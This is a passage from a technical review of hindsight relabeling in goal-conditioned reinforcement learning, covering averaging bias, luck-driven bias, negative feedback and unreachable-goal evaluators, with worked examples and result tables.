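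where ∝ means "proportional to".

Eysenbach and colleagues split this into two steps. The averaging step merges the policies for all tasks into one average behavior β, weighting each task by how often the agent was working on it when it visited the state. The improvement step multiplies β by Q, making actions that tend to produce e more likely.

The improvement step is sound. If the average behavior achieves e with probability m, then choosing the next action from the reweighted probabilities changes this to m + Var(Q)/m, which is never less than m. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a more general version for a single fixed criterion of success. Imitating only the successful attempts cannot lower the success rate, and at every state the relative gain from the next action equals the variance of Q divided by the square of its mean.

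The gain can be tiny, though. In Russo's example, an agent picks at random between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. The improvement step may therefore gain less than the averaging step loses.

### A worked example

This example simplifies a problem from the paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, which also had a third task that used action 2. There is one state, and each attempt consists of one action. The designer asks for task A and task B equally often. Action 1 always completes A and also completes B with probability 0.3. Action 3 never completes A but completes B with probability 0.4. The agent starts with the best policy for each task, action 1 for A and action 3 for B, so its success rate is 1 on A and 0.4 on B.

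Now let the agent make 1,000 attempts, 500 for each task. The 500 attempts at A all use action 1. They all complete A, and 150 of them complete B as well, so those 150 also count as examples of B. The 500 attempts at B all use action 3, and 200 succeed. The other 300 complete nothing and drop out of the training data. (The loss of the information in such misses is a limitation that *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) addresses.)

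The examples for B therefore consist of 150 uses of action 1 and 200 uses of action 3. A policy that imitates them takes action 1 with probability 3/7 and action 3 with probability 4/7. Its success rate on B is 3/7 × 0.3 + 4/7 × 0.4 = 0.357, down from 0.40, even though every example was a success at B.

Repeating the procedure makes it worse again. The table separates the two steps.

| Round | Success on B before | After averaging | After improvement | New share of action 3 in the policy for B |
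|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.357 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.335 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.322 | 22% |

In the first round, averaging lowers the success rate on B by 0.05 and the improvement step raises it by only 0.007, because the two actions do not differ much in how often they complete B. The policy for A never changes, so half of all attempts always use action 1 and keep adding examples of B that use it. Each round cuts the share of action 3 by at least a third, and the success rate on B tends to 0.30, the rate for action 1 alone.

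Asking the agent only for B would help, but more data would not, since these are exact calculations. If B were the only task, there would be nothing to average it with, and each round would multiply the ratio of action 3 to action 1 by 4/3. An agent that started with equal use of both would take action 3 about 95% of the time after ten rounds. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that, with exact updates, training on a single outcome always leads to the best policy for it. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the opposite advice for HER, which was to train on many goals even if only one matters.

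A single state is the worst case for averaging. If two tasks take the agent through different states, their actions are not averaged together, and if they need the same actions, pooling the data gives more reliable estimates. Averaging does harm when tasks share states but need different actions there. In a small navigation problem with two goals, Eysenbach and colleagues asked for one goal nine times as often as the other. OCBC learned a nearly optimal policy for the frequent goal but not for the rare one, because the average behavior mostly led to the frequent goal.

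### Why the theorems allow this

The worked example is consistent with the theorems about GCSL because the second theorem requires deterministic dynamics, and in the example the same action sometimes completes B and sometimes doesn't. If every action either always or never completed B, Q would be 1 or 0, and the improvement step would remove every useless action no matter how common averaging had made it.

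The first theorem has no such condition, but it only gives a lower bound on performance. GCSL raises this bound, but performance can still fall as long as it stays above the bound. Each round also has new data and therefore a new bound, so the theorem does not relate performance in one round to performance in the next.

The proof of the first theorem shows which step introduces averaging. It starts from a score that counts only attempts that reached their assigned goal. In the example, these would be the 200 successful attempts at B, all with action 3, and a policy that maximized this score would stay at 0.40. The proof then gets to GCSL by adding the attempts that ended at some other goal. Their log-probabilities are negative, so adding them can only lower the bound, which remains valid. But it also changes which policy scores highest. In the example, these are the 150 attempts at A that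 pull the policy for B towards action 1.

The example is not quite GCSL, because in GCSL an attempt ends in exactly one state and cannot complete two tasks. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a case that fits GCSL exactly. The agent takes one action and ends in one of two states, which are also its two goals. Each action leads to its own state with a probability of 0.6 and to the other with a probability of 0.4, so the best policy succeeds 60% of the time. After one round of GCSL from that policy, the agent picks the right action only 60% of the time. Its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, and further rounds do not change it.

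Most robot simulators are much closer to deterministic than this, which may be why GCSL does well in them. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, proved that GCSL and related methods converge to optimal policies when the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are close enough to deterministic, performance is near-optimal after any finite number of rounds. They could extend this to the limit of infinitely many rounds only under extra conditions, such as a single best action in every relevant situation. These results assume a finite number of states and unlimited data. Štrupl and colleagues considered building on the lower bound from the GCSL paper but found it of little use, since α may be large in any given round and nobody has shown that it shrinks to zero.

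### Dividing out the average

Eysenbach and colleagues propose a remedy called normalized OCBC. It trains a second policy, π_N(a | s), which imitates all the recorded actions without looking at the goal and so learns the average behavior. By the formula above, dividing the OCBC policy by this average leaves a quantity proportional to Q. The method then multiplies the result by the agent's previous policy for the same task, β(a | s, e):

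new policy ∝ [π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)] × β(a | s, e)

In the worked example, the OCBC policy for B takes the two actions with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7, and the average behavior takes each half the time. Dividing the first policy's probabilities by the second's gives ratios of 6/7 and 8/7, which are proportional to 0.3 and 0.4. The previous policy for B always took action 3, so the new one does too, and the success rate stays at 0.40. To use the new policy, the agent samples several actions from the old one and picks one at random, weighted by the ratios, without having to train a separate value function.

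Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two methods on three versions of the five GCSL tasks. On the original tasks, the median gain from normalization was 3%, which they call negligible. To skew the actions, they replaced the agent's own attempts with a fixed dataset in which a trained policy took its preferred action only 5% of the time, and the median gain was 149%. To skew the goals, they narrowed the range of goals, for example by using only half of the possible door angles, and the median gain was 62%.

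These tests confirm that averaging matters beyond toy problems, but how much it matters depends on how skewed the data are. A dataset in which 95% of the actions are deliberately poor is an extreme case, but skewed goals are more realistic, since few designers need every goal equally often. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the original tasks were "accidentally easy" for imitation because their data are close to uniform. If so, GCSL's good results on those tasks may not extend to a household robot that spends most of its day on a few common chores.

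Even with normalization, the Q in the formula is calculated as if the agent will follow its average behavior after the current action. This makes no difference when each attempt has only one action, but in longer attempts an action may look poor only because the average behavior would follow it up badly. To prove that the method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter. An attempt made for one task may serve as an example of another only if the agent's policy for the other task would have produced the same actions with the same probability, to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

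With this filter, a finite number of states, actions and tasks, and a perfect learner, the final policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this bound is 19,800ε. The highest possible return is 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00005. A filter that strict would remove nearly all the relabeled failures, because a failure is useful mainly when the agent did something its policy for the achieved goal would not have done.

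Multiplying by the previous policy has a similar drawback. If a robot reaching for the shelf happens to find a better way to get to the counter, plain OCBC can adopt it at once. Normalized OCBC adopts it only slowly if the old policy for the counter rarely took those actions, and never if it did not take them at all.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran their main experiments without the filter, so the convergence proof does not cover the version that produced the gains of 149% and 62%. They tested the filter separately on the four-rooms task, where it did not lower performance.

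## What if the outcome was reached by luck?

GCSL is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if the dynamics are deterministic, and HER has a similar weakness. When an action's result is partly random, relabeling makes risky actions look safer than they are. HER relabels a transition with an outcome only if that outcome occurred, so the replay buffer gains extra copies of an action's successes at reaching the outcome but no extra copies of its failures.

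### A risky shortcut

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two ways. A shortcut gets it there in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops it into a pit. A safe path always works but takes two more steps. If the reward is 1 on arrival and γ is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.60 and the safe path is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the robot should take the safe path.

Now let the robot try the shortcut 100 times with this goal, while HER stores four relabeled copies of each attempt.

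| Result | Attempts | Original entries for the goal | Relabeled entries for the goal | Relabeled entries for the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60 | 60 | 240 | 0 |
| Fell into the pit | 40 | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The buffer holds 340 entries for the shortcut and this goal, of which 300 are successes. The learner's estimate for the shortcut is 300/340 = 0.88, so it prefers the shortcut. Its estimate for the safe path stays at 0.81 because that path has no failures to undercount.

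Collecting more attempts does not help, since the proportions stay the same. More relabeled copies make the error worse. The estimate is 0.75 with one copy per attempt, 0.82 with two and 0.93 with eight. Attempts at other goals also increase the error. If the robot takes the shortcut another 100 times on its way somewhere else, the buffer gains 240 successes for this goal and no failures.

### Proof of the bias, and an early remedy

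In 2018, Plappert and colleagues described an extreme case, an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. In hindsight, this action looks like a perfect way to reach wherever the agent landed. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, studied a very similar action, which moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They proved that HER's value estimates, if they converge, overrate this action for every goal and in every state where the agent can still move. In their experiments, HER learned to choose it every time.

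They also proved that HER is unbiased when the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. This helps explain why HER, like GCSL, does well in robot simulators.

In an earlier paper, *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) introduced the term "hindsight bias" for HER but explained the bias differently. They argued that it comes from assuming that the policy would have taken the same actions under the new goal. To correct for it, they made relabeled rewards higher than original ones, for example by halving the penalty on relabeled entries. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, reaching a target with an arm and flicking a spinner, and the opposite adjustment slowed it down.

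These results are useful but have little to do with luck. The policy's actions under the new goal are just as uncertain in a deterministic world, where Blier and Ollivier found no bias. ARCHER's remedy would not help in the shortcut example. Doubling the relabeled rewards multiplies both estimates by 1.8, to 1.59 for the shortcut and 1.46 for the safe path, so the learner still wrongly prefers the shortcut.

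### Giving the failures their proper weight

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, worked out how much relabeling distorts the probabilities. In simplified form, among the entries labeled with goal g, the next state s′ appears to follow action a with probability

P(s′ | s, a) × P(label g | s′) / P(label g | s, a).

In the shortcut example, every entry in which the robot arrived has the goal as its label. Of the entries that ended in the pit, only the originals, one in five, have this label. The share of all entries with this label is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Among entries with this label, the shortcut therefore appears to succeed with probability 0.6/0.68 = 0.88, which matches the count above.

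The correction, known as importance sampling, weights each entry by the inverse of this distortion. A success counts as 0.68 of an entry and a failure as 0.68/0.2 = 3.4 entries. The 300 successes then add up to 204 and the 40 failures to 136, so the corrected estimate is 204/340 = 0.60, which is the true value.

Weighting can't make up for missing entries, however, such as failed attempts that ended somewhere else. USHER (unbiased sampling for HER) therefore also labels some transitions with goals drawn at random, regardless of what happened. It estimates the labeling probabilities with a network that predicts which goals the agent will later achieve. Its value function takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy is pursuing and the one that determines the reward.

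Schramm and colleagues compared USHER with HER on several tasks with random events:

- In a small grid world, the short route crossed a square with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER took this route, while USHER took the longer, safe one.
- In a driving task with a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light and USHER learned to wait.
- A simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%.
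- A wheeled robot could take a faster route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly every time and HER about half the time. On the physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER 4 of 10.

The physical test is too small to add much evidence. The robot also replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, so it could not react to what happened during the test. The simulated results are more convincing, especially because USHER matched HER on three nearly deterministic Fetch tasks. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

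Plappert and colleagues had suggested importance sampling in 2018 but expected it to make training too noisy. Schramm and colleagues limited the weights to reduce the noise, and got the best results with a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3. In the shortcut example, these limits would lower the estimate only to 0.82, still just above the value of the safe path. In practice, USHER leaves some of the bias in place to keep training stable.

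Their theory also implies that when goals vary continuously, as positions do, even uncorrected HER with two goals as inputs would eventually learn the right values for the goal it is pursuing. A relabeled position almost never equals the original goal exactly, so the only entries for that exact goal are original ones, which have the right proportion of failures. But a neural network generalizes between nearby goals, so inflated values for neighboring goals can still affect the estimate.

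Another solution is to update every goal after every step, as Kaelbling does and as Matthews and colleagues do. The outcome then no longer determines which goals a transition updates. In the shortcut example, each of the 100 attempts would count once for the goal, giving 60 successes in 100. Updating every goal requires a finite list of goals.

### Outcomes the agent did not cause

An achieved outcome may have little to do with the agent's actions, either because it was reached by luck or because it would have happened anyway. Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, illustrate the second case with a soccer player who misses the ball completely at a penalty kick. The ball stays on the spot, and relabeling treats the miss as a successful attempt to leave it there. The same happens whenever a robot arm fails to touch the box it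 should push.

Their remedy, Filtered-HER, discards a relabeled transition if its new goal was already satisfied before the action. They tested it on three simulated tasks that involved picking up a ball and throwing it at a target. Over 15 runs per task, ordinary HER had a success rate close to zero, and the filter raised it on all three. The unfiltered agents performed worse but mostly had higher value estimates for their starting positions.

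Manela and Biess call this a bias, but it differs from the one in the shortcut example. Missing the ball does leave it where it is, and a table with a separate value for every goal would record this correctly. The harm probably arises when a network is trained on thousands of such examples and generalizes from them to goals elsewhere. The filter also suits tasks that end on success better than tasks in which the object has to stay at the target, because there the robot needs to learn to leave the object alone.

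A moving object can get past this filter. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes an air hockey task in which the puck slides down to the robot's end of the table unless the robot hits it. If the robot misses, relabeling the attempt with the puck's final position as the goal rewards the robot for missing.

Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions (HInt) keeps an attempt for relabeling only if the agent influenced the target object. To detect influence, it uses a learned model to predict an object's next state twice, once with all objects present and once with a possible cause removed. HInt counts an interaction if the actual next state is much less likely under the second prediction. It then looks for a chain of interactions from the robot's actions to the target object, for example from action to gripper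 to block. It takes the relabeled goal from a moment after the chain has reached the target object.

HInt learned at least as fast as the methods it was compared with, sometimes with as little as a quarter of the experience. On test data in which half the cases were interactions, the better version of its model for detecting interactions was wrong 5% of the time for a robot arm pushing a block and 11% of the time for air hockey. Chuck and colleagues add that the method may be of little use for walking robots and could do harm in driving, where an interaction may be a collision.

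However, HInt does not detect luck. A robot that survives the risky shortcut caused its own arrival, so its attempt would pass HInt's test.

### Imitating lucky attempts

Imitation has its own version of this problem, separate from the averaging of policies for different tasks. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning in which the outcome is an attempt's total reward. The best-known method of this kind is Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of neural network as language models.

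In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action that always earns 1 and two gambles. One gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes earns 1. In data from an agent that chose at random, a third of the attempts that earned 1 used this gamble. A policy that imitates those attempts therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and earns 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

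Paster and colleagues proved a general condition for when such imitation works, given unlimited data. A policy can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that an attempt achieved it gives no information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Arriving by the shortcut fails this condition, because we can infer from the arrival that the robot did not fall into the pit.

Their remedy, ESPER, first groups the attempts so that an attempt's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward, rather than its own reward, and trains a policy to imitate attempts with a given label. In the shortcut example, the lucky and unlucky shortcuts would end up in one group with the label 0.60, and the safe attempts in another with the label 0.81. A robot asked for 0.81 takes the safe path, whereas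 with ordinary labels a robot asked for the highest recorded reward, 1, takes the shortcut.

The table shows each method's best average reward, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a value-based method for fixed datasets.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
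| Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Decision Transformer's result on Connect Four, which it elsewhere gives as at most 0.2. On the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve Decision Transformer.

ESPER works with rewards, which it can average. It is less clear what to do when the goal is a place or an image, since the average of two outcomes, such as reaching the goal and falling into a pit, is usually neither outcome. Paster and colleagues did not test such goals. ESPER also depends on a good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to the choice of settings.

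### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions in the Fetch pushing task. Methods that rely only on imitating their own attempts were highly sensitive to the noise, which the researchers attribute to the assumption of deterministic dynamics. GCHR performed best under the noise. This suggests that a method built on HER can still work with moderate noise, at least when the robot can correct a slightly wrong push.

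Unold and Franczyk (2026) report a clearer failure in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*. They added HER to a learner that builds if-then rules to predict what its actions will do. In one test, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes. In 500 test attempts, the basic learner reached the goal 46 times on average, the learner with ordinary replay 52 to 63 times, depending on the settings, and the learner with HER only 30 to 36 times. The researchers suspect that the agent learned false rules from states it had slid into by chance.

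That may be right, but the poor results may be partly due to throwing away the successes. Their published algorithm stores an attempt only if it failed. Reaching the goal ends an attempt, so a failed attempt never contains the goal, and relabeling can never choose it as a new goal. The inflated count in the shortcut example therefore cannot arise for the real goal here.

### Would the same actions work again?

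A designer with a simulator can test for luck by resetting it to the state before the action, repeating the action several times and counting how often the outcome recurs. A robot that survived the shortcut once would survive five repeats in a row only 8% of the time.

Each repeat has to draw new values for everything that was random. In the throwing task, where the wind stays the same for a whole attempt, repeating a throw in the same wind would make a lucky throw look reliable. In longer attempts, the policy should also be free to react instead of replaying its recorded actions. A car that waits for the green light can reach its goal every time, but its recorded actions would fail if the light changed at a different moment.

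Repeating actions on a physical robot is slow and may be dangerous. The designer can instead use the records from before relabeling to count how often the same action in a similar state led to the outcome. The count has to include attempts at every goal, or it will again leave out the failures.

An outcome that the agent did not cause will pass this test, because a box that nobody touches stays in the same place every time. To catch these cases, the designer has to leave out the action and check whether the outcome still occurs.

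## What is lost when the original goal is dropped?

A failed attempt teaches two things. A hockey shot that goes wide shows how to hit a spot to the right of the net, and it also shows that this shot does not score. Testing whether the result was luck can confirm that the same shot would hit the same spot again, but it doesn't show how to score.

In HER, Andrychowicz and colleagues store each attempt under its original goal as well as the relabeled one, so the agent also learns from having missed the original goal. The miss lowers the estimated value of those actions for that goal, which makes other actions look better by comparison. GCSL keeps only the relabeled copy, so its training data doesn't show what the agent was originally aiming for.

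### How habits reinforce themselves

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to go to the left end or the right end, each half the time. Its starting policy moves right whatever the goal. After 100 attempts, GCSL has relabeled every attempt with a goal on the right, and every recorded action is a step to the right, so it has no examples with a goal on the left. For those goals the network can only generalize from goals on the right, so it will probably output "right" again, and the next 100 attempts will look the same. About 50 of the attempts were originally aimed at the left end and showed that moving right does not lead there, but GCSL discarded this evidence when it replaced the goals.

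GCSL's optimality theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent takes every action with some nonzero probability while collecting data.

In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, a group at Ulm University ran a similar experiment with a point that moves around a plane. Before training, they updated each policy ten times on the single action "right", then gave it goals all over the plane. GCSL never overcame this bias, and neither did a variant that gives more weight to better actions. Both lost nearly all the randomness in their action choices almost immediately. The group's own method, GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), recovered and did almost as well as it had without the initial updates.

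HER combined with DQN also failed to recover, even though it keeps the original goal and therefore the evidence of failure. Too little exploration may be part of the reason, since the agent has to try something else to benefit from that evidence, and this version took a random action only once in 1,000 steps. A version of HER that chose its actions more randomly recovered partially.

### GCSL with negative feedback

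GCSL-NF trains a network to estimate p(g | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to a final state near goal g. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Each action has its own estimate, so all of them can be low at once, unlike in GCSL, where the action probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others.

Training combines two losses. Both use the cross-entropy H(x, y) = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x), which for a given target y is smallest when the estimate x equals y.

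The positive loss uses relabeled goals, as GCSL does. For a recorded action a_t in state s_t and a later state g′ from the same attempt, it is

H(p(g′ | s_t, a_t), 1) + α × the sum of H(p(g′ | s_t, a), 0) over all actions a,

with α = 0.2. The first term raises the estimate for the recorded action, and the sum pulls all the estimates down a little. If an action makes up a share f of the recorded actions for some state and goal, a perfect learner ends up with an estimate of f/(f + 0.2). This is 0.83 for an action the agent always took, 0.33 for one it took a tenth of the time and 0 for one it never took.

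The algorithm has to estimate how close the attempt came to the original goal without a success test from the designer. A second network, sim(s, s′), learns from the agent's own attempts whether two states are close. It is trained to treat states as close if they are within five steps of each other in the same attempt, and as distant if they are further apart or come from different attempts. Two points on either side of a wall therefore count as distant even if their coordinates are nearly the same. Some states from different attempts are actually close together, so the output is a rough score rather than a true probability.

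The corrective loss compares the final state s_T with the original goal g:

γ^(T − t) × H(p(g | s_t, a_t), sim(s_T, g)).

If the attempt ended far from g, the similarity is near 0 and the loss lowers the estimate for every action the agent took, whereas the loss raises those estimates if the attempt ended close to g. The discount factor γ gives less weight to actions early in the attempt. The algorithm adds the two losses with equal weight.

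In the corridor, each failed attempt to reach the left end lowers the estimate for "right" under that goal. Eventually another action has a higher estimate, and the agent tries it. GCSL-NF can therefore explore without taking random actions.

The corrective loss penalizes every action in a failed attempt. If a robot carries a mug to the shelf and drops it at the last moment, the loss also penalizes picking up the mug, although discounting reduces this penalty. The Ulm group acknowledges that the method cannot identify why an attempt failed. The cause may be a bad action, a disturbance, a faulty motor or an unreachable goal.

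### Where negative feedback helps

The table shows the distance from the goal at the end of an attempt, averaged over five random seeds. "Contrastive" is a method that learns by contrasting the states an attempt reached with states from other attempts, without using the original goal. HER uses DQN in the first five rows and DDPG in the last three.

| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | HER | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
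| Open plane | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Plane with an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.213 |
| Four rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.668 |
| Navigation by laser scanner | 0.344 | 0.435 | 0.734 | 0.659 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.465 |
| Four rooms, controlling acceleration | 0.387 | 1.267 | 0.457 | 0.296 |
| Fetch arm: reach | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Fetch arm: push | 0.049 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.060 |

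Negative feedback helps most when the direct route is blocked or the task has an intermediate stage, such as getting to the puck before pushing it. It helps little or not at all on easy tasks. On the open plane, HER and the contrastive method ended slightly closer to the goal than GCSL-NF, and plain GCSL did best at reaching with the Fetch arm. Even where GCSL-NF did best, it did not always solve the task. In the four rooms, it ended 0.495 units from the goal on average, in a space 2.4 units wide.

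The comparison with GCSL is more convincing than the one with HER. In the first five rows, HER was trained with a reward based on straight-line distance instead of the binary reward that had worked better for it in earlier tests. For the laser scanner, this distance is between two sets of readings, which is a poor measure of how far apart two places are. HER also failed to learn Fetch pushing here, although it had solved a similar task in 2017.

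A further test on the plane with an obstacle compared training with each loss alone and with both. The agent got stuck with only the positive loss, improved slowly with only the corrective loss, and did best with both. The positive loss dominated early in training, and the corrective loss made up a growing share later. This makes sense because an unskilled agent misses nearly everything and learns more from a few examples of what works than from many of what doesn't.

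The group also changed the goals during training, keeping them all in one of the four rooms for 20,000 attempts and then moving them to the room diagonally opposite. GCSL-NF recovered its earlier performance. GCSL had the worst results throughout, since attempts that ended in the old room kept counting as successes for goals in that room.

In the laser-scanner task, GCSL-NF also kept learning when the researchers added moderate noise to the readings or replaced a small share of the actions with random ones. At the highest level they tested, 7.5%, it barely improved during training.

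### Rules that apply only in training

Relabeling can also hide rule violations, because a route through a forbidden area still counts as a good demonstration of how to reach its endpoint.

The Ulm group tested this with a circular danger zone in the middle of the plane. Whenever an action would have led into the zone, they set its target to 0 in both losses, regardless of the similarity network's output. In some versions they also blocked unsafe actions during training or replaced them with safe ones. For testing, they removed all these measures and ran 5,000 attempts for each method and setting. Almost all versions of GCSL-NF reached their goals accurately and stayed out of the zone's inner core. Plain GCSL also learned to avoid the core better when the researchers replaced its unsafe actions during training, but it reached goals less accurately.

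In another test, an agent traveling between two opposite corners had to pass through a different third corner in each direction. The researchers discarded relabeled segments that skipped the required corner and treated every complete attempt that broke the rule as a failure. GCSL-NF learned the detour much more reliably than HER, which received a penalty for each violation. The researchers also had to apply this penalty to HER's relabeled copies, or a forbidden shortcut would have counted as a success at reaching the place where it ended.

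The group calls this rule history-dependent because whether a move is allowed depends on where the agent has already been. But the policy needs no memory, because the agent can tell the direction of travel from the goal and learn a fixed detour for each goal. A rule such as "visit the charger once, at any time" would be a harder test. In both experiments, the designer also had to write the rule as a check that a program could apply.

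### Labeling outcomes as failures

A simpler option is to give some attempts no relabeled goal. The researchers who identified the averaging problem in imitation also tried this, in a row of cells where an agent had to learn to move far to the left or far to the right. In one version, every cell except the starting cell counted as a success for one of the two tasks. In the other, only the outermost cells did, and the rest counted as failures for both tasks. Nobody asks the agent to fail, so labeling an attempt as a failure has the same effect as deleting it.

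Suppose an agent takes four steps, each to the left or right at random. If ending anywhere to the right of the start counts as success, 5 in 16 attempts succeed on average, and 80% of the steps in those attempts go right. If only the cell furthest to the right counts, 1 in 16 attempts succeeds on average, and all its steps go right. The strict label gives better examples, but after 16 attempts there is a 36% chance of having none, compared with 0.25% for the loose label.

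The experiment showed the same trade-off. Failure labels reduced the bias in the learned policies but increased their variance, so the policies were worse with little data and better with a lot. The researchers therefore suggest labeling more outcomes as failures when more data are available. They also advise against asking the agent to fail during data collection, because this would add failing behavior to the average that the other policies imitate.

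The corrective loss in GCSL-NF can lower the estimate for an action, but a failure label does not. In the corridor example, the agent always moves right, so deleting attempts would never produce an example of moving left.

### Goals that nobody can reach

When every training goal is a goal that some attempt achieved, the learner never sees an impossible one. It could therefore judge every goal to be reachable and make no errors on its training data.

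This matters for agents that plan by setting themselves intermediate goals. In many of these agents, a learned model called a generator proposes states to aim for, sometimes including states the agent cannot reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) call the resulting plans delusional in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They built a grid game in which the agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and defeat a monster. Some proposed states are never possible, such as a picture of the game without the agent in it. Others are possible in general but not from the current state. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so once it has picked it up, it can never have only the shield.

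Their remedy is an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to get from its current state to a proposed goal. After each step from s to s′, the estimate for goal g moves towards

- 0 if s′ satisfies the goal, plus 1 for the step just taken
- infinity if the attempt ends at s′ without satisfying the goal
- 1 + the current estimate from s′ in all other cases.

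This resembles Kaelbling's count of steps. The count is zero at the goal, which anchors the estimates when the goal is reachable. Without that anchor, each update pushes the estimate for an unreachable goal higher. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, so the planner can reject a goal that the agent is unlikely to reach in the time available.

This works only if the training data includes unreachable goals, which depends on how the researchers choose relabeled goals. The table compares HER's "future" and "episode" strategies with two new ones.

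| Strategy | Source of the relabeled goal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Future | Later in the same attempt | All unreachable goals |
| Episode | Any moment in the same attempt | Goals that do not occur in that attempt |
| Per-task | Any attempt at the same task | States that do not exist |
| Generate | The generator's own proposals | Few nearby, reachable goals |

Suppose the agent picks up the sword and then the shield. No state in this attempt has the shield without the sword, so the evaluator cannot learn from "episode" goals that such a state is now out of reach. "Per-task" can take such a state from another attempt in which the agent picked up the shield first. "Per-task" extends HER's "random" strategy, which did worst in the 2017 experiments. Although goals unrelated to an attempt are poor examples of how to act, the evaluator can use them to learn what the agent cannot do.

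Zhao and colleagues mainly used a mixture of 50% "episode", 25% "per-task" and 25% "generate". The proportions are a trade-off. With a fixed amount of training, each impossible or distant goal replaces a nearby one, and the researchers consider nearby goals the most important to judge correctly.

In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently impossible and about 5% were impossible from the current state. If each plan had five intermediate goals drawn independently at these rates, about 34% of plans would contain at least one impossible goal. The true share may be higher, because a planner that searches for the shortest route will favor impossible goals that appear close.

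The researchers added the evaluator to Skipper, a planning agent that chooses among many possible routes, and LEAP, one that commits to a single chain of intermediate goals. They trained the agents on 50 layouts of the game and tested them on new ones, with 20 random seeds. With the evaluator, both agents chose impossible goals less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. LEAP failed so often on the full 12 × 12 grid that the researchers reported its results on an 8 × 8 grid instead. The evaluator also improved Dyna, an agent that learns partly from imagined steps, by rejecting imagined states that Dyna could not reach in one step.

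No mixture was best in every case. In the sword-and-shield game, where most of the difficulty came from temporarily impossible states, Skipper did best with "episode" and "per-task". In a simpler game without items to collect, "episode" with "generate" did better. A designer who doesn't know which kind of impossible goal to expect therefore has reason to include both "per-task" and "generate".

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the generator and the evaluator need different training data. A generator trained on "future" goals proposed temporarily impossible states much less often than one trained on "episode" or "per-task" goals. This makes sense because the generator should learn to propose reachable states, while the evaluator has to distinguish reachable states from unreachable ones.

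Zhao also argues that the evaluator can reduce goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. It can do so only if the wrong goal is also unreachable. A robot that should put a mug on the shelf can easily put it on the counter, so the evaluator would not reject the counter as a goal.

The evaluator can also rate a goal as impossible when it is only too hard for now, because it estimates whether the agent's current policy will reach the goal. The evidence comes entirely from small grid worlds, where the researchers could calculate which states were reachable. They adapted the method to Dreamer, a much larger planning agent, but did not have enough computing power to produce results.

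### Learning about every goal at once

If the designer can list all the goals in advance, nobody has to choose which ones to use for relabeling. Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), a method from Matthews and colleagues, updates all the goals together. Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. With 512 goals, updating them all slowed training by only 34% compared with updating a single goal.

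Every step then provides negative examples as well as positive ones. In the game Craftax, collecting a fourth piece of wood earns a reward for the goal of having four pieces but not for the goal of having five. The researchers put more emphasis on the agent's accidental successes, since failures are plentiful with any method. Their experiments do not show how much the negative examples contribute on their own.

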